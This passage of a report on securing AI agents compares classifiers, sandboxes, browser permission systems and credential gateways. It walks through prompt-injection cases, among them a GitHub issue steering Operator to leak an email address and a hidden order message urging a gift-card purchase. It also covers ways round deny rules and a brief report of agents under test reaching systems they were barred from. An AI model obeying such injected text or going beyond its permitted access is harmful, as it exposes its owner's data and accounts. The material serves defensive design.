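Anthropic's posts contain an answer to most of this. A fixed rule can't judge what the user intended. The command that deletes a branch on a shared server is the same whether the user asked for the deletion or only for a tidy-up, so a rule must allow it in both cases or block it in both. Sandboxes need constant adjustment, and the survey of settings shows that people annoyed by restrictions write rules that permit nearly everything. Anthropic also argues that the classifier doesn't have to be flawless to be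 much safer than no checks.

That is a good argument for a classifier, but it doesn't explain why the default should lack a sandbox. Auto mode works with the sandbox, which would limit the damage from some of the actions the classifier misses. In March, Anthropic still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By September, its guide listed the isolation needed for auto mode as "None", with a sandbox or container as an extra layer. A user who accepts the defaults therefore relies on the classifier for most shell commands.

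Fixed rules also differ in strength. A deny rule in Claude Code compares the text of a command with a pattern, so a command worded differently may get past it and have the same effect. A sandbox checks what the program tries to access, however the agent worded the command. Willison's case is strongest for sandboxes, but it is weakest for actions like the tuner's email, because a sandbox can't check the recipient.

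### How Codex divides the work

OpenAI's Codex can also use a model as reviewer, but it keeps the sandbox in place. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers. The sandbox mode limits what commands can reach, and the default is usually the current project folder with no network access. The approval policy determines when the agent must ask for approval, typically when a command needs to go beyond those limits.

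These requests normally go to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an option that sends them to a separate reviewer agent instead, while the file and network limits stay the same. OpenAI gives much the same reason as Anthropic, that agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission. Users can also turn off both the sandbox and the prompts, a setting OpenAI calls full access.

The two products therefore send different actions to their reviewers. Codex's reviewer sees only requests to leave the sandbox, so an agent can ruin files inside the project folder without review. Wu and colleagues point out that most of the harms in their tests would never reach Codex's reviewer. Claude Code's classifier reviews shell commands that act inside the project, but if it wrongly approves one and the owner hasn't turned on the sandbox, the command runs with all of the account's permissions.

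For its own staff, OpenAI requires Codex to stay in the sandbox and manages its network access centrally, allowing expected sites, blocking unwanted ones and asking about unfamiliar ones. Claude Code can now work similarly when its sandbox is on. The agent lists the websites a command needs, the classifier reviews the list and the command together, and approval gives only that command access to those sites.

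## Limits on what a browser agent can do in a logged-in session

The network rules in Codex and Claude Code can block an agent from a website, but an agent that is allowed to reach the site can do anything there that the owner's login permits. This matters most in a browser, where the owner is usually logged in to many sites at once. Since late 2025, researchers and Google have published several designs for giving an agent only part of that access.

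### Every open login at once

An agent operating a browser has the owner's full authority on every site where the owner is logged in, because the browser sends the owner's cookies with every request. Nunzio Fiore, whose company Memori sells software for managing agents, says in Cyber Security 360's *Con l’architettura agentica di Chrome Enterprise il browser è un'altra cosa* that the agent inherits access to everything the person has opened.

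A browser's same-origin policy normally stops code on one site from reading data on another. An origin is roughly a site's address. A malicious page can't read the owner's mail in the next tab, but an agent can read both tabs and carry text between them. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a University of Washington project, demonstrated data theft by this route on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser. It also found the preconditions for the attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, though an attacker would still need a successful prompt injection.

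*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent, a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into misusing its access on someone else's behalf. A user asks the agent to investigate an issue on GitHub, where anyone can post. The issue contains instructions to open the forum Hacker News, where the user is logged in, copy the user's private email address and send it to the attacker's site.

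### Why clicks are hard to check

When an agent clicks, a permission system receives only the click's position on the screen, which doesn't show whether the click will open an email or delete one. Restricting the agent's tools doesn't solve this. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from going directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. There are too many routes to a page for anyone to list and block them all.

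### How ceLLMate checks requests

ceLLMate, the system that Meng and colleagues published in December 2025, ignores the clicks and checks the HTTP requests that they produce. HTTP is the protocol that browsers and websites use to exchange messages. A request to delete a project looks the same to the website whether the agent clicked a button or pressed a key. The system works in five steps:

1. A website's developers publish an agent sitemap, which matches requests to named actions. In the example for Amazon, a request to send something to the checkout's `place-order` address has the name `PlaceOrder`.
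2. The developers, or someone else the user trusts, write policies for these actions. A policy can allow an action, deny it, or allow it on a condition, such as a total below a certain price.
3. The user describes a task, and a language model chooses the sites and the smallest sufficient set of policies. The model sees the user's request and the policy descriptions but no web pages, so a page can't influence its choice.
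4. The user reviews the choice and can change it.
5. A Chrome extension intercepts each request from the agent's session and applies the policies. It also blocks requests to unrelated sites.

Some conditions need information that isn't in the request. Amazon shows the basket's total on the checkout page, for example, so the extension reads it there and stores it until the agent places the order. It can also count orders, to stop an agent with a $50 limit from placing two orders of $49 each.

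ceLLMate's threat model assumes that an attacker can put text on a trusted site, for example in a product review, or control a site that the user visits by mistake. The attacker may then take over the agent completely. ceLLMate trusts the browser, the people who write the sitemaps and policies, and the user's request. It also assumes that the agent can't change browser settings, open local files or use developer tools.

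### What the ceLLMate tests found

The ceLLMate paper tests the system's blocking on GitLab with two tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting it. For both, the model correctly chose permission to read and write issues. ceLLMate then blocked all 12 scripts written to carry out an attacker's goals directly, as if the attacker already controlled the agent. These goals included stealing access tokens, deleting projects and adding the attacker's login key.

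Scripts made this a harder test than the prompt injections in WASP, the public benchmark that supplied the tasks, because those injections succeeded less than 17 per cent of the time against every model the researchers tried. But all 12 goals required actions that the policies prohibited, so the test didn't cover attacks that use only permitted actions. An attacker could still make the agent post a harmful comment where comments are permitted, because ceLLMate doesn't check their content. The study also doesn't show how many ordinary tasks agents can finish under such policies across many sites, which the researchers say no existing benchmark can measure.

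ceLLMate added little delay. Loading 11 GitLab pages took 13.93 seconds without it and between 14.94 and 16.02 seconds with it, depending on the length of the sitemap. The increase of 7.25 to 15 per cent, or about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds a page, is usually much less than the time the model takes to choose its next action.

Choosing the policies is less reliable than enforcing them. In a test of 209 tasks involving shops, travel sites and code-hosting sites, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly the right policies at least 94 per cent of the time in every category. On the 32 shopping tasks that also required details such as a price limit, accuracy ranged from 81 to 97 per cent.

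Some mistakes gave the agent too little authority to finish, and others gave it authority it didn't need. One model, asked to add a sofa under $300 to a wish list, chose permission to add it to the shopping basket. The user is supposed to catch such mistakes in step four. Anthropic's study of approval prompts suggests that many users would miss them, although one review per task is less tiring than one per action.

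ceLLMate has other gaps too. It can't interpret WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates, and it doesn't track whether text from a stranger led to a permitted request. If a sitemap leaves out an important action, the user is no safer from it than before. Sitemaps also take work, and the researchers wrote theirs by hand for 51 GitLab functions. They expect developers to do this because developers want to protect their users, but a shop also profits when agents buy things, so its incentive to restrict purchases is weaker.

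### How AC4A restricts data and buttons

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, March 2026) attaches permissions to the data itself, which each application arranges in a tree. A calendar, for example, might divide into years, months and days. A permission combines part of the tree with an action, usually read, write or create. Permission to read June 2026 covers every day in that month but doesn't allow the agent to read July or add an event in June.

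AC4A applies the same permissions whether an agent calls an application's API or uses its website. For an API call, the application supplies a function that works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent has and allows the call only if nothing remains. If a call needs to read January and February but the agent has permission only for January, AC4A refuses the call and shows the user that permission for February is missing.

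AC4A uses a configuration file to link parts of a web page to data and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A places a dark box over any part the agent has no permission to use. Anything the file doesn't mention stays visible.

AC4A's threat model treats the agent as untrusted, whether it is malicious, manipulated or mistaken. It treats the application, its configuration and the person who grants permissions as trusted. Sharma and Grossman claim that AC4A limits what a manipulated agent can reach, not that it prevents prompt injection.

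The permission system was demonstrated on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking. In the game, an agent with read permission could see past games but not delete them. The booking used Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent allowed to read the calendar for June 2026 couldn't read July or add an event on 29 June. It couldn't book a flight until the user gave it permission to create that booking, and even then it couldn't read the credit card details.

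The researchers triggered these refusals to show that the mechanism works. They don't report results on an attack benchmark, how much time AC4A adds, or how accurately a model chooses permissions. There is therefore less evidence for AC4A than for ceLLMate, and nobody can yet say which is faster or safer.

AC4A is better suited than ceLLMate to tasks whose needs change along the way. ceLLMate's permissions stay fixed until the user changes them, and its current version handles only tasks given in a single request. With AC4A, a blocked agent can ask for another permission, look for a way around the problem, or have a model propose a permission for the user to approve. In AC4A's "YOLO" mode, the model grants the permission itself, which Sharma and Grossman warn provides no security beyond a log.

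Permissions in AC4A last until someone removes them. If a user lets an agent edit one calendar event, the agent could later delete another event on the same day. Progent, another system, attaches its rules to tool calls instead of data.

### Reading orders without buying

Suppose a piano tuner buys strings and felt from an online shop that has saved her card. She asks an agent to add up what she spent there between July and September. One seller has hidden an instruction in an order message, telling the agent to buy a gift card. The agent needs to read her orders, but it doesn't need to be able to buy anything.

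With ceLLMate, the shop's sitemap might define `ViewOrders`, `UpdateBasket` and `PlaceOrder`. The model chooses a policy that allows only `ViewOrders`, and the tuner confirms it. The agent opens her orders, reads the hidden instruction and tries to put a gift card in the basket. The extension recognises that request as `UpdateBasket` and blocks it.

With AC4A, the tuner grants permission to read orders from those three months. The configuration file marks the shop's buying buttons as needing permission to create an order, so the agent sees dark boxes in their place. If the agent uses the shop's API instead, AC4A blocks the call that places an order.

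| What the agent tries to do | ceLLMate | AC4A |
|---|---|---|
| Read this quarter's orders | Allows it | Allows it |
| Read last year's orders | Allows it unless the shop offers a narrower policy | Hides them |
| Buy the gift card | Blocks the request | Covers the button or refuses the API call |
| Buy one set of strings for under $50, with the tuner's permission | Can enforce the price and the number of orders | Can't yet enforce a price limit |

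AC4A could also hide the tuner's home address on an order page while showing the prices. Once ceLLMate allows the request for the page, the agent can read everything on it. But covering a button is weaker than blocking a request if the page has another way to buy, such as a keyboard shortcut that the configuration file missed.

AC4A can work without the shop's cooperation. Sharma and Grossman wrote a working configuration for Outlook without Microsoft's help, but they warn that such configurations can stop working when a site changes its pages. ceLLMate also lets outsiders maintain sitemaps, which carries much the same risk.

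### The limits Google has put in Chrome

Chrome's own agent, auto browse, works on ordinary websites without sitemaps or configuration files. It controls pages with simulated mouse and keyboard input, as Jacobs explains in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"*. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* describes the agent's January 2026 launch for paying subscribers in the United States. By October, subscribers in India could use it on computers and Android phones, according to Kanchwala in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

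According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Chrome restricts the agent to origins relevant to the task, and the component that chooses them doesn't receive untrusted web content. The full design has one list of origins that the agent may only read and another of origins where it may also click and type. Google initially built a simpler version with only the second list.

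A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but not the page, for much the same reason that Claude Code hides tool outputs from its classifier. If the critic rejects an action, the agent must change its plan, and repeated failures can return control to the user.

Chrome also asks the user to confirm before the agent visits sensitive sites, such as banks, which it recognises from a fixed list. It asks again before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't read directly. For purchases, messages and similar actions, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to" pause.

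Google's more recent account, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), describes the same three limits and adds that Chrome's history now labels pages the agent visited. It doesn't mention whether Google has added the read-only list. Berschadski also states more firmly than Parker that Chrome requires approval for high-stakes actions. Parker's wording is probably safer to rely on, because Chrome can request approval only for actions it recognises as high-stakes.

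For the tuner, the limit on origins would keep a manipulated agent away from her bank and her mail. It couldn't let the agent read her orders but stop it from buying a gift card, since both happen at the shop. Putting the shop on a read-only list might, but the agent may need to click through menus to find her orders. Preventing the purchase therefore depends on the critic or the confirmation. Google runs automated attacks on the system to find weaknesses, and its *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes testing auto browse on thousands of simulated websites. But Parker and Berschadski give no figures for how often attacks succeed.

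Google engineers are also working on limits for other companies' agents. Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) describes the engineers' November proposal to change WebDriver BiDi, a protocol that lets programs control a browser. The protocol was designed for software testing, so it gives the controlling program almost unlimited access. Under the proposal, an agent would start with only default permissions and request access to particular sites and commands. The user could see which tabs the agent was using, pause it or withdraw a permission.

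Chrome would enforce Google's proposed limits on AI agents even if an agent had no safeguards of its own. Infobae's *Google prepara nuevas restricciones para frenar a los agentes de IA* (2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent compare products in a shop but blocks an external payment site. That block wouldn't stop the agent from buying a gift card if the shop already had the user's card on file. Permission to click would also cover delete buttons as well as ordinary ones. The proposal is still at the prototype stage and has no release date.

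Websites could help by describing their controls to agents. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Chrome Releases Early Preview Of WebMCP* describes a system that lets a site offer named functions, such as one for buying a ticket. A browser could then let the tuner's agent list orders but not place them, provided the agent couldn't click the ordinary buy button instead. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* explains that the functions' descriptions or results can carry prompt injections. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a simpler file in which a site states how agents may use its interface. But the site's rules may allow much more than the tuner's task needs.

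### Why the desktop is harder

One screenshot of the desktop may show the tuner's accounts, a private message and a code from her bank, unless something hides the other windows. The agent can also copy text from one program and paste it into another, so keeping the programs' files separate doesn't stop it from moving information between them.

The operating system can detect where the agent clicked and which window received the click, but usually not what the click did in the program. In the tuner's accounting software, the button that prints an invoice might be next to one that deletes it. The deletion could change a local file, update a database or send an encrypted message to a server. Browsers send most important website operations as HTTP requests, but desktop programs have no equivalent format that a single checker could read.

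Checks at a lower level are possible but crude. The operating system can stop a program from writing to a file, but it can't easily distinguish correcting an invoice from ruining it. Meng and colleagues similarly note that network filters outside the browser can block traffic reliably but may also affect unrelated activity. A checker could use the button labels that many programs provide for screen readers, but some are missing or vague, and a label like "OK" doesn't show what the user is agreeing to.

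An agent with desktop access can also get around limits set inside the browser. It could switch off the ceLLMate extension or open a second browser without it. ceLLMate's threat model assumes that the agent stays within web pages, so it doesn't cover these cases.

### Separate accounts, separate machines and confirmations

A separate account works well when the service can give it fewer rights. A company's accounting system might offer employees a login that can view invoices but not change them, and an agent could use one too. An ordinary shop may offer no such login, and a new customer account wouldn't contain the tuner's past orders. She could instead create a browser profile that is logged in only to the shop. This would protect her mail and bank from an agent confined to that profile, but the agent could still buy things, and she would have another login to maintain. Removing her saved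 card would make buying harder, but she would then have to enter it for each purchase.

A separate computer or virtual machine protects the files and programs on her laptop, even from an agent with full desktop access. She would have to set it up, keep it updated and copy over whatever the agent needs. As with Yue's mailbox, the separate machine doesn't reduce what the agent can do with her login. A gateway could keep the login credential out of the agent's reach, but the gateway would still need rules about which requests to allow.

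Confirmations require no new accounts or machines, but they take the user's time and depend on the software detecting when one is needed. They suit rare actions with clear consequences. If the tuner buys strings once a month, completing the payment herself takes a minute, but approving every message from an agent that answers forty customers a day would risk approval fatigue.

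## Gateways that hold the credentials for the agent

An access gateway can keep an owner's passwords and keys where the agent can't read them and add them to the agent's requests. OpenClaw users got a strong reason to want this in early 2026, when attackers uploaded hundreds of skills designed to steal keys and passwords.

### Keys that every skill could read

An agent that works with Gmail, GitHub and Slack needs a credential for each. The owner usually puts them in a settings file or environment variables, where any program the agent starts can read them. According to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, OpenClaw kept its keys in one unencrypted file that every skill could read. A weather skill could therefore read the key to the owner's mail.

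Auth0 sells a service for managing such keys, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same weakness. A skill gets all the authority of the agent that loads it, so it can act through the accounts the agent is already using and may not need to steal a key.

Anyone could upload a skill to ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12 per cent. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) attributes 335 of them to a single campaign, which it also calls ClawHavoc. Underhill (2026) described the report on 3 February in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*. By 16 February, Koi's count had reached 824, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8 per cent. The security news site The Hacker News (2026)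 reported that a second group, OpenSourceMalware, had flagged the same campaign.

Most of the malicious skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video summarisers. Their instructions told the owner to first install another program, which was malware. The Mac version copied saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys used to log in to other computers. Two other skills contained hidden code that gave the attacker control of the machine when the agent used them. Koi describes only one skill, disguised as a weather tool, that read OpenClaw's own key file and sent the contents to an outside website.

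Auth0 reports instead that nearly all the malicious skills targeted the key file, and that malicious skills made up about 20 per cent of the marketplace. Koi's account is better evidence, because Koi examined the skills and lists them by name. The difference matters for judging what a gateway could have prevented. If OpenClaw's keys had been in a gateway, the weather skill would have found nothing to steal. But the gateway wouldn't have helped an owner who ran the fake installer herself on a laptop with saved passwords. Koi counted uploads, so its figures don't show how many people lost anything.

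### How a request gets its key

Gateways differ in detail, but a full one handles a request in about six steps:

1. The agent sends a request without the key, or with a meaningless stand-in for it.
2. The gateway identifies the agent, often from a temporary token that works only at the gateway.
3. It checks the request against a policy and refuses anything the policy doesn't allow.
4. It adds the real credential and forwards the request to the service.
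5. It filters the reply before passing it to the agent.
6. It records the request and the decision in a log.

Programmers call the fourth step credential injection, which is unrelated to prompt injection. The order of the steps can vary. The gateway described in *HTTP Egress Proxy*, documentation from the access-control company Permit, logs its decision before the request reaches the service. Some gateways don't filter replies, which can expose the key to the agent if a service repeats the request's headers in its reply, as some testing tools do.

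ZenML, which makes software for running AI workflows, publishes a working example small enough to run on a laptop. In its *Credential proxy*, an agent has to look up a fact in a private wiki that accepts only requests with a valid token.

An easy way to give an agent access to a wiki is to put the wiki's token in an environment variable that the agent's shell can read, so the agent can include it in requests. But a wiki page could contain a line telling the agent to send the token to a stranger's website before it continues. If the agent obeys, the shell fills in the token and the stranger can then use it, with no crash or alarm to reveal the leak.

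In the safer arrangement, the agent runs in one container and a proxy in another, and only the proxy has the token. The agent requests the wiki page without a token, and a network setting directs the request to the proxy. The proxy recognises the wiki's address, adds the token and forwards the request. The wiki sends back the page as before. If the agent now obeys the hidden instruction, the variable is empty and it has no token to send to the stranger. ZenML suggests checking this by listing the variables in the agent's container during a run.

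The agent still holds one token, which lets it use the proxy but can't open the wiki on its own. ZenML acknowledges that this token doesn't limit what the agent may request. The proxy adds the wiki key to every wiki request, whether the request reads or changes a page.

| What a manipulated agent tries | Key in the agent's environment | Key in the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Send the key to a stranger | The stranger gets a working key | The stranger gets nothing |
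| Delete a wiki page | Works if the key permits it | Works if the key permits it |
| Copy a wiki page to a stranger's website | Works if the network allows it | Works if the network allows it |

### Why a hidden key can still do damage

Hiding a key from an agent stops the agent from leaking it, but the agent can still abuse it through a gateway that adds the key to every request it receives. Such a gateway is a confused deputy of the kind Hardy described, since it uses its own authority for anyone who can direct the agent. *OpenClaw is not for the enterprise*, a blog post from the data software company Redpanda, is therefore wrong about abuse when it argues that an agent "can't leak or abuse what it can't see."

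Suppose a company keeps its projects on a web service, and an agent sends the request `DELETE /v1/projects/42`, either by mistake or because of a prompt injection. A gateway that only hides the key will identify the agent, add the key and forward the request. The service then deletes the project, even though the key stayed secret and the log recorded the request accurately.

To prevent the deletion, the gateway needs a rule about which operations the agent may perform. A sample policy in NVIDIA's *Providers v2* allows `GET` requests, which read data, to addresses under `/v1/projects/` but denies `DELETE` requests to them. A gateway with this policy would block the deletion but still let the agent read the project.

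Such rules are easy to get slightly wrong. If the owner denies `DELETE` but allows requests that overwrite, the agent can replace a project's contents with a blank page. Listing the permitted operations and refusing the rest is safer. Some services, such as Railway's API, receive every operation at one address, with the operation named inside the message. A rule about addresses therefore wouldn't have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, and the gateway would have had to check the message for `volumeDelete`. NVIDIA's policy format has fields for operation names, which someone has to fill in.

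For databases, the owner can often limit what an agent can do through the account's permissions. The software company Infisical sells a gateway that logs an agent in to databases and servers without showing it a password. According to Infisical's *AI Agents*, the owner controls which accounts the agent may use, for how long and with whose approval. The company doesn't describe any check on individual database commands, but the owner can rule out deletion by giving the gateway a read-only account.

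Keeping the password secret from the agent is still useful. A thief who steals the piano tuner's mail password can log in from his own computer long after she has closed the agent. If the password stays in a gateway, he can act only through the agent and only while it runs. He could still get the agent to send him her invoices, though, unless a rule restricts who it can email.

### Combining the agent's rights with the user's

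When several people share an agent, a gateway also has to determine whose permissions apply. One approach is permission intersection, which allows the agent to do only what both it and the person using it are permitted to do. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that summarises documents from the engineering and finance departments. The examples of Alice and Carol come from Red Hat, while Dana is an added example.

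| Person | What the person may read | What the agent may read | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Engineering, finance | Engineering, finance | Engineering, finance |
| Carol | Human resources | Engineering, finance | Nothing |
| Dana | Finance, human resources | Engineering, finance | Finance |

Because of the intersection, the gateway refuses if Carol asks the agent to summarise finance documents that she isn't allowed to open. The rule also works in the other direction, so the agent can't use Dana's access to personnel files.

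Red Hat's demonstration stores its documents in S3, Amazon's file storage. When Alice gives the agent a task, the agent presents a token that names them both. The gateway works out which folders both are allowed to access and requests a temporary key to those folders from Amazon. In the demonstration, the key expires after 15 minutes. Unlike ZenML's proxy, the gateway gives this key to the agent. Someone who stole the key could use it, but only for those folders and only until it expires.

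Red Hat prefers this arrangement where a service supports it, because Amazon checks every later request itself instead of relying on the gateway to block bad ones. But Amazon still gets the limits from the gateway, so if the gateway computed the overlap wrongly, Amazon would enforce the wrong limits, which could allow everything the underlying role can do. For services such as Slack that don't offer keys with fine-grained permissions, Red Hat suggests that the gateway filter requests itself.

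Permission intersection doesn't achieve least privilege. Alice may want a summary of one engineering document, but the agent gets access to everything in two departments. To limit access to that document, the gateway would also need information about the task.

It also works poorly when people share a conversation. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock describes an agent in a channel with Alice, who is allowed to see revenue figures, and Bob, who isn't. If the agent summarises a discussion using Alice's access and Bob then asks about it, the answer could reveal the figures. Limiting the agent to what everyone in the channel is allowed to see would prevent this but make the agent much less useful. Silverlock doesn't think anyone can yet build a complete solution.

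Anthropic's shared Slack agent doesn't use the members' permissions. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that the agent has its own account on each service, with rights that an administrator chooses. This keeps members' private documents out of the channel. But it presumably also lets members benefit from access they don't have themselves, so the administrator has to choose rights that suit everyone who can talk to the agent.

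### Wirken

Wirken is an open-source program that combines both kinds of gateway. It connects chat apps to agents, as OpenClaw does, and also holds the credentials the agents use. Its makers assume that someone can turn any agent against its owner, and they try to limit what such an agent could reach. Help Net Security's *Wirken* gives an overview, and Wirken's August 2026 documentation explains how the program's parts work.

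Each chat app has its own process, which holds only that app's credentials and proves its identity to the gateway with a cryptographic key. The Slack process can pass on Slack messages, but it can't run tools or read Telegram conversations. An attacker who exploited a bug in that process should get only the Slack connection. OpenClaw's gateway, by contrast, holds all the chat connections in a single process.

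Wirken keeps credentials in an encrypted vault and adds them when it contacts a chat service or an outside tool. Outside tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving tools to agents. A separate proxy starts each tool and gives it only the credentials assigned to it, so a Slack tool can't read the GitHub key. Neither the agent nor the model receives any credentials.

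Wirken runs shell commands in a disposable container that has no network connection by default. If Docker isn't available, it doesn't run them, whereas Claude Code by default runs shell commands unsandboxed when its sandbox can't start. The owner can give a channel limited internet access through a proxy that checks the name of each site.

Wirken divides actions into three tiers:

| Actions | When a person must approve |
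|---|---|
| Using files in the workspace, searching the web | Never |
| Running shell commands, using files elsewhere | The first time, after which the approval lasts 30 days |
| Deleting things, using credentials, making network requests | Every time |

Help Net Security describes the first tier as read-only, so the two accounts differ on whether an agent may change workspace files without asking. The design should produce fewer prompts than asking about every command, and it reserves them for the actions that could do the most harm. Anthropic's study of approval fatigue suggests that this will help only if third-tier actions are rare, which they won't be for an agent that makes network requests all day.

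In a shared channel, one person's approval in the second tier covers everyone who writes there. If a manager approves shell commands on Monday, a trainee can have the agent run one on Friday without an approval prompt. Permission intersection would instead check the trainee's own rights. The container limits the harm, but a team can't rely on these tiers to give its members different rights.

Before an action runs, Wirken writes it to a log with the name of the person who triggered it. Each entry includes a fingerprint calculated partly from the entry before it, and the agent's key signs the latest fingerprint after every turn. If someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. An attacker who controls the owner's account could rewrite both the log and the local copy of the key used to check it. Owners can detect this only if they keep another copy of the key on a different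 machine. The log can't stop an action, but it can help an owner find out what happened.

Wirken's makers list several other gaps:

- MCP tools and the program that contacts the model open their own internet connections, which Wirken doesn't control. A manipulated agent might therefore send data out through a connected tool.
- Wirken scans incoming messages for signs of prompt injection, but it only flags them and lets them through.
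- An owner can turn off the container, and shell commands can then read or rewrite files that Wirken relies on for its security.

Help Net Security adds that the agents share the gateway's memory, since only the chat connections run as separate processes. A prompt injection alone can't read that memory, because the model only produces text. But a bug in the code that runs the agent might expose the memory's contents.

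Wirken's makers wrote in August that they had built and tested a compiler check that rejects any code that would let one channel reach another, but that the working program didn't use it yet. The separate processes kept the channels apart instead. *Cloudflare Agents Week*, a flyingpenguin blog post recommending Wirken, goes further and claims that the compiler rejects any such code.

### OpenShell and the keys in its sandbox

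NVIDIA's OpenShell is the sandbox and gateway that NemoClaw uses for its agents. NVIDIA's pages seem inconsistent about whether an agent inside OpenShell can read the owner's keys. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (2026), a marketing page from March, says the agent receives credentials as environment variables, which an agent can normally read.

According to NVIDIA's *Providers*, the variables contain placeholders, and a proxy outside the agent's control replaces them with the real keys as a request leaves. NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* describes the same arrangement for NemoClaw. So on NVIDIA's account, an agent can't read a key that the owner has registered with OpenShell. The placeholders don't protect a key that the owner leaves in an ordinary file inside the sandbox, such as the settings file of a copied project.

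The proxy has to decrypt a request to replace a placeholder in it. This also lets it check what the agent is asking for, which Claude Code's proxy can't do. If the proxy finds a placeholder it can't replace, it rejects the request. If the owner hasn't set up the proxy to decrypt traffic for a site, it forwards the placeholder unchanged and the login fails.

OpenShell can also limit operations. When the newer version of the system is switched on, each service has a profile that combines its credential with rules on which sites, types of request and programs are allowed. The built-in GitHub profile lets only GitHub's command-line program and Git contact the service. They may read and write through GitHub's API but only read from its main site. An owner who wants an agent to read GitHub issues and change nothing would have to write a stricter profile.

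According to NVIDIA's documentation from May 2026, the rules determine which sites an agent may contact but don't yet restrict each credential to its own service. If the policy allowed a second site whose traffic the proxy decrypts, a manipulated agent might be able to send its GitHub placeholder there and have the proxy insert the real token. An attacker who could read requests to that site would then have the token. ZenML's small demonstration avoids this problem because its rule adds the wiki token only to requests to the wiki.

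### Cloudflare's shrinking permissions

Silverlock's model is a design for companies to build from, whereas Wirken and OpenShell are programs that people can install. Its premise is that a company should authorise each action separately, much as NIST, the US standards agency, recommends in its tenets for zero trust. Before a task starts, an administrator defines a template of the operations it needs. The system then limits the agent, for the whole task, to the operations in the template that are also allowed by the agent's rights, the rights of the person who started it, and the data owner's rules.

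The agent program gets a credential that expires when the task ends. The credential works only with a second key, which the harness holds and the model never receives, so a stolen credential is useless by itself. The harness enforces limits on tool calls, where it can distinguish reading a record from changing it, and a separate network control blocks connections to unapproved destinations.

The most unusual part is what Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions when the agent reads sensitive data. His example is an agent that compares a payment company's report with two internal ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. It starts with permission to fetch the report, read the ledgers, open a support case with the payment company and post the summary. When the report arrives, the harness holds it back until the system has withdrawn the agent's access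 to the payment company. The agent then sees the report and goes on to the ledgers.

One ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries, the harness blocks the attempt, even though the task originally had that permission. The agent can still post its summary, but the summary has a fixed format with no room for free text, so it can't carry the account history. In Willison's terms, the system removes the agent's way of sending data out once the agent has private data.

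Under this method, an agent that finds a real discrepancy after reading the ledgers can't open the support case that would resolve it. Somebody has to authorise a new task, and Silverlock deliberately doesn't let a person restore the old permissions during the run. He also expects broad rules to block harmless actions along with harmful ones. The method suits nightly accounts better than open-ended jobs.

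Silverlock's model is better than OpenShell at handling permissions that are dangerous only in combination. Reading a ledger and opening a support case are each harmless on their own, so a fixed list of allowed requests would permit both. But NVIDIA documents software that owners can run, while Silverlock offers a worked example and no measurements. Cloudflare sells the kind of network services his design needs. He admits that the design can't prevent a leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls, or through any route that bypasses the checks.

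### What a gateway costs

The owner has to set up the gateway, register each credential and write a policy for each service. That setup isn't enough for some tools. OpenShell's proxy handles keys in a request's headers or address, but a few services expect the key in the request's body. NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* gives the example of a web search tool that works only after the owner applies a special setting. Infisical's gateway can't yet open accounts that require a second login factor, so an agent may be unable to use a company's most carefully protected accounts. Wirken's container can't download a missing package unless the owner grants network access.

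Convenient defaults can cancel part of a gateway's benefit. By default, Infisical lets the agent use every account that the person starting it could open, which is usually more than one task needs, according to its documentation. The agent can't steal those passwords, but it has as much excess authority as before. Owners can limit access by naming the accounts when they start the agent, which takes one extra setting per account.

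A gateway also concentrates risk. If it stops working, every agent behind it loses access to its services, and an attacker who takes it over may get every key at once. Red Hat's gateway is the only part of its system that holds the master credentials, which in the full design include database administrator passwords. Keeping them there is still better than giving them to every agent, because one small program that never runs commands chosen by a model is easier to protect. GitHub divides the work for its agent workflows among a firewall, a proxy for model traffic and a gateway for tools, but it has to trust all three.

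None of this helps if the agent can bypass the gateway. Programs in the sandbox can ignore a proxy setting, so Wardyn, a small open-source project, gives the sandbox no outside connection except through the proxy. A program that ignores the setting then cannot reach outside systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that agents under test had reached outside systems they were not supposed to touch, which is a good reason to remove other routes instead of telling the agent not to use them.

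An agent can also bypass the gateway by using other credentials on the machine. Infisical's sandbox hides the owner's Infisical login but lets the agent read the folders where programmers keep keys for Amazon's cloud and for remote servers, so that everyday tools keep working. A manipulated agent could use those keys directly, without sending the request through the gateway. OpenClaw has a similar gap because it keeps the model provider's key from its cloud workers but gives them a shared GitHub token. For sensitive work, Infisical recommends giving the agent its own identity with narrow permissions and running it on a separate machine that holds nothing else worth stealing.

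## Permissions fitted to the task in Progent and in revocable grants

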